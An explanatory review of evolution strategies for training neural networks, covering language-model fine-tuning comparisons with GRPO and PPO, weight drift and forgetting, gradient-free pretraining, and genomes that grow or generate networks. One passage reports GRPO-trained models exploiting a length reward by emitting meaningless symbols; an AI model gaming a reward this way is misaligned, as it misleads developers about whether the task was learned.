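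Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) made the method popular with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error from rewards, and usually relies on gradients. Running on 1,440 processor cores, the evolution strategy trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. After an hour of training on Atari games, it scored higher than a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 games and lower on 28. It needed three to ten times as much play as the standard method, but less computation for each minute of play.

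In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues used only mutation and selection, without averaging the mutations, to train networks of about four million weights on Atari games. The results were competitive with reinforcement learning. On some games, simply picking the best of many random networks beat a well-known gradient method, so the success may be due more to the games being easy than to the search method.

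Both studies used tasks where the only feedback is a score. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) compares evolution with gradient descent more directly, by training a network of about three million weights to recognise handwritten digits, a task for which an exact gradient is available. With a large enough population, the evolution strategy came close to the accuracy of gradient descent, but it needed far more computation. In three million dimensions, 10,000 random directions capture only about a three-hundredth of the gradient's squared length, while backpropagation computes the full gradient.

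### Fine-tuning language models

For several years, the 2017 results seemed to mark the method's limit, because language models have thousands of times as many weights as the networks trained then. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, then applied it to seven open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They used it only to fine-tune the models, that is, to train them further after they had already learned from a huge amount of text.

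The main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number with basic arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Models are usually trained for such tasks with reinforcement learning, and Qiu and colleagues compared their method with two versions of it, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, one model writes several answers to the same question, and gradient descent makes the above-average answers more probable. An evolution strategy instead makes altered copies of the model, and each copy writes its own answer.

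With a population of only 30, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO, raised it by 21.4 and 17.9 points using the same number of scored answers. The evolution strategy raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither GRPO nor PPO got it above 0.5 per cent. The researchers used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run.

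Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for matching the length of a reference answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this reward by producing a few meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this in any run, and their scores varied much less from run to run. The researchers suggest that the cause is averaging over many changed copies of the model, which filters out tricks that work only for one exact setting of the weights. This is plausible, but averaging would not prevent tricks that work with many different settings.

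A population of 30 is surprisingly small. Qiu and colleagues say that earlier work used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest population in the 2017 work by Salimans at 1,440, which is still far more than 30.

Sarkar and colleagues addressed a practical obstacle to large populations. A network's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices, and generating and applying a separate random change to every entry is slow. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each change by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, but a change of the simplest kind needs only 8,192 random numbers. The changed copies of the network can then share the main calculation with the original matrix, and each adds a correction that takes little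 computation. Adding many of these changes together removes the tight restriction on the form of each one.

With a large population, EGGROLL trained models with a billion weights about a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies, reaching 91 per cent of the speed of running the model without training it. On the same hardware and in the same time, a model of 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a single graphics processor, while GRPO had memory for only 64. EGGROLL also improved a model of 14 billion weights, too large for GRPO on the available machines, from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

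### Did evolution strategies really beat reinforcement learning?

Later tests were less one-sided. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. They describe the gap as 3 to 4 points, but it was 22 points on Countdown with a Llama model. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer Qwen model with four billion weights, and the evolution strategy scored 1.5 to 5 points higher on all four tasks.

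| Study | Model | GRPO on Countdown (%) | Evolution strategy on Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The first four rows are the most informative because they cover the same models and the same puzzle. When Abdi's team ran GRPO, it did nearly four times as well with the Qwen model and nearly three times as well with the Llama model. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead over GRPO therefore seems to come from how well each team got reinforcement learning to work. The evolution strategy's own results held up, and they improved for the Qwen model.

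Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods the same amount of computation. They measured the chance that a single answer is correct and the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. The second measure is useful when a computer can check answers with little computation. The first three models in the table were trained on school mathematics and evaluated on six different tests. The last was trained on harder mathematics and evaluated on four mathematics tests.

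| Model | One answer: before / GRPO / evolution strategy (%) | Any of 32 answers: before / GRPO / evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

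GRPO was better for single answers with every model, and the evolution strategy was better over 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate on the kinds of answer that already work, so repeated attempts become more alike. Ba and colleagues report that a concurrent study, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), found the same pattern. The differences are small, though, and the evolution strategy slightly lowered the single-answer score of the 7-billion-parameter model.

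Together, the tests support the claim that evolution strategies are roughly as good as reinforcement learning for fine-tuning models of this size. This is more modest than the first paper's claim, but it would still have surprised most people who knew the 2017 results.

### Random drift and forgetting

Abdi's team also examined how training affected abilities it did not target. They trained a Qwen model on Countdown and measured its scores at intervals on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With the evolution strategy, Countdown scores stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag scores kept falling, to about 10 per cent below their best. With GRPO, HellaSwag scores stayed level. Researchers call such a loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and it would be a serious defect in a system meant to keep learning while in use.

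The evidence on forgetting came from one small model, one training task and one test. Hoy and colleagues instead trained their model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 rounds of training per task, learning a new task clearly damaged performance on earlier ones, but with 100 rounds it largely did not.

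Both teams found that the evolution strategy moved the weights much further than GRPO did, by a factor of about 1,000 in Abdi's experiment and about 90 to 110 in Hoy's. Hoy and colleagues explain the difference as a random walk. Most directions in a large network have almost no effect on the score for the task in hand. In those directions the update just adds up random numbers, and nothing pulls the weights back. The expected size of this drift follows from the formula

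(distance moved)² = *α*² × *d* × *T* ÷ *N*

where *d* is the number of weights, *T* the number of rounds and *N* the population.

The formula closely fits their measurements. They used *α* = 0.00075, a population of 30 and 100 rounds per task. For four billion weights, it predicts distances of 87, 122, 150 and 173 after tasks one to four, and the measured distances were 87, 123, 150 and 173. Nearly all the movement was therefore drift, and the useful part was too small to show up in the total. GRPO reached similar accuracy by moving a distance of 1 to 2.

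Drift that doesn't change Countdown scores may still affect other abilities, which would explain the forgetting. But in Ba and colleagues' runs, the evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, and scores on other tasks mostly held up. They could also undo most of the smaller weight changes with little loss on the trained task. They blame the earlier forgetting on overfitting, because Abdi's team had trained on only 200 examples.

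Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so both studies that found forgetting fit this explanation. But GRPO trained on equally few examples without the same loss, so a small training set can't be the whole cause. Based on the drift formula, two changes should reduce forgetting. Stopping as soon as the new task stops improving reduces *T*, and using a larger population reduces the drift in each round. However, stopping early may sacrifice some accuracy, and a larger population requires more computation.

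### Why a population of 30 can be enough

The random walk also helps explain why the method works, because it suggests that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. Noise in the many directions that hardly affect the score is mostly harmless if the steps are small.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) explains how large the population has to be. A small population produces a large, noisy step, which loses part of its gain wherever the score curves downwards. A larger population reduces the noise, so the gain per step rises at first. Once the noise is low enough, enlarging the population further adds little. Measurements during fine-tuning on Sudoku puzzles followed this pattern.

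Larger models may need fewer copies. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 copies on school mathematics problems. After 300 rounds, the smaller population scored 3.5 points lower than the larger one with a model of 0.5 billion weights, but only 0.5 points lower at 1.5 billion and 0.3 at 3 billion. The result for the largest model is weak evidence, because that model already scored about 90 per cent and had little left to gain with a population of any size.

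The fine-tuned model must also learn fairly little. Hoy's longer runs scored 30 copies of the model in each of 300 rounds. If each copy received a mark out of 200, one mark carried fewer than 8 bits of information, and all 9,000 marks together carried less than 9 kilobytes, while the model's weights take up about 8 gigabytes. Yet such a run raised the model's Countdown score from 20.5 to 78.6 per cent. The model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic, and the search mainly changed how reliably it did so.

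Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested an extreme form of this idea by dropping the repeated rounds. They made up to 5,000 copies of a trained model, each with a random change, kept the 50 that did best on some sample questions, and combined those copies' answers to each new question by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this method was about as accurate as PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, though running 50 copies means each answer takes more computation. In Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that improved a score rose with model size. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

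By contrast, they found almost no improvements around an untrained network. They demonstrated the difference with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Before training, a thousand random changes to its weights had almost no effect on its predictions. After training on waves, lines and other shapes, similar changes produced many different plausible curves, and some fitted a new straight line well. If the network had trained only on straight lines, it already predicted the new line almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve the prediction.

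Gan and Isola conclude that specialists for many tasks lie close to the weights of any large, well-trained model. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from random weight changes but found that they do not depend on changing the weights. They left the model unchanged and gave each voting copy a fixed random bias towards some words over others. On a set of mathematics problems this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random weight changes with the same number of candidates. On Countdown, voting among varied answers from the unchanged model worked as well as either method. Selecting among candidates mattered more for weaker models, whose answers are less reliable.

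*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search in 18 models that kept the 20 random changes out of 300 with the best results on school mathematics, then tested them on new questions. The search found real improvements in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes still helped on the new questions. The others had presumably scored well by chance on the questions used for selection.

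Much of the success of random guessing therefore comes from voting, so that success is weaker evidence about the weights than it first appeared. This criticism does not apply to evolution strategies, which produce a single model that answers without a vote. In Dufour's tests, averaging the selected copies into one model raised Countdown accuracy only from 66.6 to 68.4 per cent and slightly lowered the mathematics score. The large gains that evolution strategies achieve in one model seem to need many rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

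### Tasks that provide no gradient

Fine-tuning suits evolution strategies for a second reason. When a model writes a whole answer and receives a single score for it, that score has no exact gradient. GRPO has to estimate an update direction from a sample of answers, and its estimate is noisy, as it is with evolution strategies. Gradient descent therefore loses much of its usual advantage when both methods learn only from scores.

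Some tasks are awkward even for that kind of estimate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) wanted models to judge their own knowledge. They asked a model a factual question, then asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, and scored the two replies together. Backpropagation can't trace an error through two separate runs of a model, but an evolution strategy needs only one score for each changed copy's pair of replies.

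They measured how well the second reply predicted whether the first was correct, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate ability. Training raised the score of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model that had no such training. Evolution is convenient for this task but not strictly required, since reinforcement learning can also use scores that can't be differentiated.

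Evolution strategies can also train networks that use low-precision arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models whose weights were whole numbers between −127 and 127. Gradient descent makes tiny adjustments, and rounding to whole numbers would erase most of them. An evolution strategy can score such a network in the same form in which it will later run.

### Training a language model from scratch

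Pretraining lacks both advantages, because the starting weights are random and contain no abilities to bring out, and an exact gradient is available at every step. *EA4LLM* (2025) describes large-scale pretraining with an evolution strategy anyway. The strategy scores each copy of the model by the average log-probability that the copy gives to the correct next token.

EGGROLL is the best-known attempt to train a network without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues used it on a small six-layer recurrent network that reads text one character at a time, keeps a running memory, and uses only whole numbers. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that large ones were essential. The best run needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text (lower is better, and pure guessing needs 8). A Transformer, the standard design for language models, needed 3.58 bits after training by gradient descent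 on batches of the same size.

The evolved network therefore did better in this comparison, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The gradient-trained network was also a weak baseline, because it was trained on only 16 sequences at a time and with the plainest form of gradient descent, rather than AdamW, the improved version developers normally use. The two networks also had different designs. Still, the experiment shows that an evolution strategy can train a language model from scratch, which few people had expected.

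Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, repeated the method on different text, with models of 8.44 million weights and about 150 GPU-hours each. EGGROLL needed 3.19 bits per byte. A simpler method, which nudges all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one and compares the two errors, needed between 2.89 and 3.04. Their own design needed 2.54. It splits the model into two independent halves, each with its own text and score, so that random changes to one half do not add noise to the other's score. They used an exact gradient for the output layer, however.

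Chaubard and colleagues also explain why model size is an obstacle. A larger model needs proportionally more random directions, and each evaluation takes more computation, so the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size. Making a model a thousand times larger multiplies the computation per step by a million, compared with a thousand for ordinary gradient descent. Splitting the model slows this growth, but the parts can then no longer learn from one another.

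Training stalled in a larger test that used too few directions for the model's size. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 355 million weights using a single random direction per step. Its error stopped falling near 8.5, compared with about 10.8 for guessing evenly among all tokens. With AdamW, the error fell below 3.0 in the same number of steps. The test is harsh because one direction is the smallest possible population. The starting point also matters, since similar methods with very few evaluations per step do work for fine-tuning, which begins with a pretrained model.

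### Has any frontier model been pretrained this way?

No developer has reported pretraining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without gradients. In the experiments by Sarkar, Chaubard and Ma, the largest network trained with random changes instead of backpropagation had 355 million weights, and its training stalled. The networks that trained successfully were far smaller. Ma and colleagues describe AdamW, a gradient-based optimizer, as the standard choice for pretraining.

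The extra computation is enough to explain why developers don't train the largest models with evolution strategies. The largest training runs now use about 10²⁷ FLOP. If an evolution strategy always needed 180 times as much computation, as in Sarkar's small experiment, such a run would use about 2 × 10²⁹. Chaubard and colleagues' analysis implies that this factor would increase as models grew. The extra computation might matter less if developers had computing power to spare but were short of text, since a larger population extracts more from the same data. However, they could also use the spare computing power for gradient descent, and nobody has shown that evolution would make better use of it.

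For now, random changes look more useful in pretraining as an aid to gradient descent than as a replacement for it. Ma and colleagues used them to estimate how sharply the error curves along each weight, which determines how far that weight can safely be moved. This estimate can tolerate much more noise than the choice of direction can. With this method, a model with 770 million weights reached in 3.9 hours the error that took 7.5 hours with AdamW. The saving assumes that otherwise idle machines perform about a thousand extra evaluations at every step.

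## Experiments that grow networks from small genomes

An evolution strategy that perturbs every weight of a network searches as many dimensions as the network has weights. A small genotype that builds the network could greatly reduce that number, and researchers have been trying to design such genotypes since about 1990. They have compressed some networks a thousandfold, though mostly with the help of gradient descent. The networks they have grown cell by cell are still tiny.

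### Grammars, dividing cells and painted patterns

In 1990 Hiroaki Kitano evolved grammar rules that generate a neural network's connections. Each rule replaces one symbol with a two-by-two block of symbols. The table starts as a single symbol and doubles in width and height each time the rules run, so ten rounds give a table with 1,024 rows and columns. Each entry in the final table is a one or a zero, which shows whether one neuron connects to another. Because the same few rules fill the whole table, patterns recur across the network.

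Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the early 1990s, resembles embryonic development more closely. It starts with one cell, and every later cell carries the same tree of instructions. One instruction makes a cell divide, and the two daughter cells then follow different branches of the tree. Other instructions change a cell's connections. An instruction can return a cell to the top of the tree, so one tree can build networks of several sizes.

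HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues published in 2009, gives each neuron a position in space. It evolves a function that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. For example, if the function depends only on the distance between the neurons, every neuron gets the same local pattern of connections, and the function can wire a sheet of a hundred neurons or a million. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, point out that HyperNEAT, which produces the finished pattern in one step, leaves out development over time.

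In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Paul Tonelli and Jean-Baptiste Mouret compared three encodings for evolved networks that can learn during their lifetime. One was direct, one was based on models from neuroscience, and one used chemical gradients much as HyperNEAT uses positions. On a simple conditioning task, the results suggested that developmental encodings could produce networks that learn better. This advantage is in the finished network and doesn't mean that the search needs less computation.

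### A small network that writes a large one

Zador had argued that the small size of the genome forces evolution to find wiring rules that work in many situations. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), he, Sergey Shuvaev and two colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The large network corresponds to the brain and performs the task. The small one corresponds to the genome and calculates the connection weight between any two neurons of the large network from their labels.

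The large network for recognising handwritten digits has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs. Each neuron has a label of ten binary digits. A pixel's label gives its row in five digits and its column in the other five, while the middle neurons are numbered in binary. The small network has 20 inputs, which take the labels of two neurons, and one output, which gives the weight of the connection between them. Running it for every pair fills in a whole layer of the large network. The labels correspond to the molecules on a biological neuron's surface that help determine which neurons it connects to.

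In each round, the researchers trained the large network briefly on images, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network had too few parameters to do this exactly, and its approximate copy became the large network's starting point in the next round. After 500 rounds, the copy performed well without any further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result before any learning | Ordinary network after training |
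|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | – |

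An untrained network with random weights gets about 10 per cent on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the score depended on which neurons each weight connected. However, the shuffled network learned much faster than usual, so some of the benefit to later learning comes just from having weights of suitable sizes.

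On the photographs, the generated networks began far ahead but then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The networks evolved by Midler and Pan Vazquez learned faster but had no better start. A good start and fast learning are evidently separate, and animals could use both.

The head start also took more training than it saved. For the digits, 500 rounds with 10,000 images each amount to about 83 passes through the training set, while an ordinary network reaches 98 per cent accuracy in about 20. For the photographs, the large network went through the training set 5,000 times. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent because it was more efficient than evolution. They acknowledge that their method is Lamarckian, because whatever the large network learns goes directly into the next genome. The experiment shows that very small descriptions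 of capable networks exist, but not that mutation and selection could find them.

### Transfer to new tasks

If the bottleneck keeps only what is generally useful, a compressed network should adapt well to a related task. But in the first test, a network generated from the digit genome learned to recognise items of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The researchers suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general features of images.

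The photographs gave a better result. A network that started from weights trained on them learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. A network generated from the genome did equally well, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and textures found in most images, while late layers are specific to the task.

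The HalfCheetah task gave the clearest sign that compression can prevent overfitting. Networks trained without compression often moved forward in odd ways, such as sliding on the runner's back, while compressed networks used a conventional gait from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within a few hundred attempts. The uncompressed network improved much more slowly because it first had to unlearn its odd movements. But this controller had only 6,092 parameters and the compression was slight, so the result may not extend to large networks.

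The labels would stay short as the network grew, since doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit. The 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain would need labels of 37 digits. A small network could therefore take the labels of any two neurons in a brain as input, though it might still be too small to generate useful weights for them. Shuvaev said in an announcement from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the team works, that the method might let a phone run a large language model by unfolding it one layer at a time. The team tested the method on images and games, but not on language models.

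*Model Connectomes* (2025) applies a simpler form of inherited wiring to a language model. The method starts with a model of 124 million weights, similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and removes the weakest fifth of the remaining weights in each of six generations. About a quarter survive, and the next network inherits only whether each is positive or negative. Recording this takes an average of 1.06 bits per possible connection, or about 16 megabytes instead of 248. However, this is still a direct encoding with no rules for growth, so it needs an entry for every possible connection and would grow in proportion to the network.

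### Wiring rules from simulated genes

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a simpler rule that is closer to biology. Each neuron expresses a few genes at different levels, and a small table gives the strength of the interaction between each pair of genes. The weight of a connection is the sum, over all pairs of genes, of

sender's level of the first gene × interaction × receiver's level of the second gene

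Suppose the sender has gene A at level 2 and gene B at level 1, while the receiver has only gene B, at level 3. If the interaction is 0.5 for A with B and −0.2 for B with B, the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.4. Gradient descent adjusts the gene levels and interactions, so the weights change only through them.

This saves few parameters if every neuron needs its own list of gene levels. For a network that connects 784 pixels directly to 10 outputs, five genes gave just over 80 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits but used half as many parameters as the network had weights. The researchers then placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's level fall with distance from a centre, like a morphogen. Each gene needed only three numbers per layer, two for its position and one for its spread. A network with an additional layer of 784 neurons reached more than 80 per cent accuracy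 with about 155 parameters, a 4,000-fold compression.

The biological rule may explain little of this result. Barabási and colleagues also tried multiplying a fixed random table by a small table of trained numbers, a method unrelated to genes or space. In the larger network, it gave about the same accuracy for the same number of parameters. Recognising digits has a low effective dimension, which several kinds of compact description can exploit. In the smaller network, however, the spatial rule outperformed the random table when there were few parameters.

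A more demanding test used handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network had to tell five new characters apart after seeing one example of each. An ordinary network reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, and a version with ten times fewer parameters reached 90.5. At 1,000-fold compression, accuracy fell to 83.2 per cent. The ordinary network's accuracy also declined if training continued too long, but the compressed networks' accuracy did not. Here a small genome prevented overfitting, with little or no loss of accuracy when compression was moderate.

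### Networks that grow one cell at a time

In all of these methods, the genome produces all the weights at once, without growth. The neural developmental programs of Najarro and colleagues grow a network, usually from a single neuron. Every neuron runs a copy of the same program, made of a few very small networks, and has a state, which is a list of numbers. In each cycle of growth, neighbouring neurons exchange their states and one part of the program updates them. A second part determines whether each neuron divides. If it does, the new neuron connects to its parent and the parent's neighbours. A third part sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

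The researchers trained some programs with an evolution strategy, using a population of 512, and others by gradient descent. The gradient-trained versions started with all their inputs and outputs in place.

| Task and training method | Parameters in the program | Network grown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (are two inputs different?), evolved | 14 | 4 neurons, 7 connections | Solved |
| CartPole (balancing a pole), evolved | 162 | 10 neurons, 33 connections | 500, the maximum |
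| Lunar Lander, evolved | 868 | 16 neurons, 78 connections | 116 (200 counts as solved) |
| Lunar Lander, gradient descent | 11,445 | 37 neurons | 130 |
| Digits in 8-by-8 images, gradient descent | 13,739 | 98 neurons | 93% |
| HalfCheetah, gradient descent | 11,889 | 56 neurons | 29 (43.1 for an ordinary method) |

In all three evolved cases, the genome has more parameters than the network has connections. The digit network began with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, and a program of nearly 14,000 parameters added just 24 neurons. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often larger than the networks they build, but note that a program stays the same size however long growth continues, so a network that kept growing would eventually be larger than its program. Further growth did not always improve performance, however. On Lunar Lander, the average score peaked at 130 with 37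 neurons and was 110 with 77.

Growth is hard to train partly because the neurons tend to become alike. Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, found that the neurons' states often converged early, after which every neuron made the same changes and the weights either exploded or vanished. To prevent this, they gave each of the first neurons a fixed identity, which its descendants inherited. They also made each neuron that had just divided or changed stop its neighbours from doing the same for two steps, as some cells do in embryos. Without the inherited identities, the programs made no progress on any task.

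With those identities, the programs learned to control four simulated bodies, including HalfCheetah and a four-legged "ant". The networks grew for 15 steps to a maximum of 100 neurons. The study also compared growth with two alternatives under the same evolution strategy. One evolved the weights of a 100-neuron network directly, and the other generated all the weights in one step from the neurons' identities, with no growth.

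Growth did about as well as the one-step method, with no statistically significant difference on any task. With only three training runs per method, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Direct encoding was slower on a reaching task, perhaps because it had more parameters to search, but it was much faster on HalfCheetah. The paper contradicts itself on the ant task, describing direct encoding as both slower and faster. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that their results show no benefit from growth over time.

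### Growth guided by chemicals

In *MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025), networks grow on a grid where cells release simulated chemicals. The genome specifies how fast each chemical spreads, how strongly it suppresses the others, and the concentrations at which a cell divides or becomes a neuron. Neurons then extend axons towards higher concentrations and connect to the neurons those axons meet.

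The first task was to grow networks with given numbers of neurons, connections and neurons without incoming connections. The 20 targets had between 8 and 31 neurons. Evolution matched every target at least once and succeeded in 85 per cent of the 400 runs, but in only a quarter of the runs for the target with the most connections. Matching three totals is much easier than producing a particular wiring diagram, and it doesn't require the network to do anything.

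The second task was CartPole. In 94 of 100 runs, the initial population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect controller, so those runs needed no evolution. Glybovets and Medvid take this as a sign that their growth rules tend to produce workable networks. They also cite a finding that more than 3 per cent of networks with random weights can balance the pole. At that rate, a population of 500 would contain about 15 successful networks on average, and almost always at least one. Success in only 94 of 100 initial populations implies that about 0.6 per cent of the random genomes worked. The two percentages come from different types of network and perhaps different standards of success, but they give no reason to think that growth helped.

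With a penalty on large networks, 72 per cent of runs produced controllers with six or seven neurons. The CartPole task needs four inputs and two outputs, so these networks had at most one extra neuron. The result shows that selection can shape how networks grow, but the task is so simple that it hardly needs a network.

*Structure as Computation* (2026) describes a larger grown circuit, with 85 neurons and 200,400 synapses. It grows from one simulated stem cell under fixed rules for switching genes on and off. After one pass through the training images, the circuit recognised more than 90 per cent of handwritten digits, and the same design reached 40.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The plain network in Barabási's study, with 7,840 weights and no middle layer, reached 93 per cent on digits after full training. LeNet-5, an older image-recognition design, reached 50.6 per cent on the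 photographs. The grown circuit can learn, but these scores don't show that growing it gave it an advantage.

### Repeated modules and a mouse's wiring

Brains contain many copies of similar circuits. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a reservoir network the same way, as a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. A reservoir's internal connections stay fixed, and training adjusts only how its activity is read. The links from one module to the next could not be copied, so a small network generated each link from the index numbers of the two neurons and the module.

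One task was to report whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones. This task, known as parity, is very hard to learn from overall scores, but the researchers introduced it gradually. They trained one module on two digits until it was more than 98 per cent accurate, then added a second module for three digits, and so on up to 40. Each module could use the previous module's answer. The second task was to report whether the latest digit matched the one a given number of steps earlier.

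The baseline was a chain in which gradient descent trained every link directly. With modules of 80 neurons, each link between two modules has 6,400 weights, and a chain that handles 40 digits has 38 such links, or 243,200 weights. The generated links needed far fewer trained parameters, and the number barely rose as the chain grew. They were also more regular, since about 3 to 7 basic patterns were enough to reconstruct most of a link of any size, while directly trained links needed many more. However, some of the small generating networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random initial values.

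Chains of small modules were also more robust to random changes in their weights when the links were generated. But Hamidi and colleagues added disturbances of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, even though the two kinds had weights of different scales. The same disturbance has a smaller relative effect on larger weights, so this could account for part of the advantage. The researchers used gradient descent throughout and left evolving the small network to later work.

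The technology company Cognizant has tried to recover growth rules from a real brain. Its framework, the Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm (CONGA), uses neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all use the same small neural network to repeatedly update their states based on their neighbours' states. The researchers trained one to reproduce measurements of where axons run in the mouse brain, then compared its internal states with the genes active at the same places. The model predicted the connections better than a fixed linear formula, but only when the researchers kept it small.

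This fits the idea that real wiring follows compact rules, but a small model may simply overfit less. CONGA's developers hope engineers can evolve new architectures by varying the recovered rules. The result so far is only a match to a wiring diagram, and a network with mouse-like wiring may have none of a mouse's abilities.

### Does growth make the search cheaper?

The grown networks are far smaller than current AI models. Those in the studies by Najarro, Nisioti, and Glybovets and Medvid had at most about 100 neurons, and so at most roughly 10,000 connections. The 85-neuron circuit had more synapses, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, has about 350,000 times as many parameters as the circuit had synapses. The BeamRider network, which a small genome generated without growth, had 3.3 million parameters, and Llama 3 has about 21,000 times as many.

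None of these experiments shows that growth makes evolutionary search more efficient at scale. The strongest compression results come from gradient descent rather than evolution. The evolved growth programs often had more parameters than the networks they built, so the search had more dimensions, when the purpose was to reduce them. For Lunar Lander, evolution had to set 868 parameters to produce 78 connections, 11 times as many as if it had set the weights directly. In Nisioti's comparison, the fairest test, growth was no better than generating the weights in one step.

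Supporters reply that the tasks have been too small. Nisioti and colleagues note that their tasks required no particular generalisation or robustness, and expect growth to become useful on suitably larger ones. They and Najarro's team also want growth to respond to the network's activity and surroundings, as it does in animals. A one-step encoding cannot do this. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Zador, call for extending genomic bottleneck methods to larger networks.

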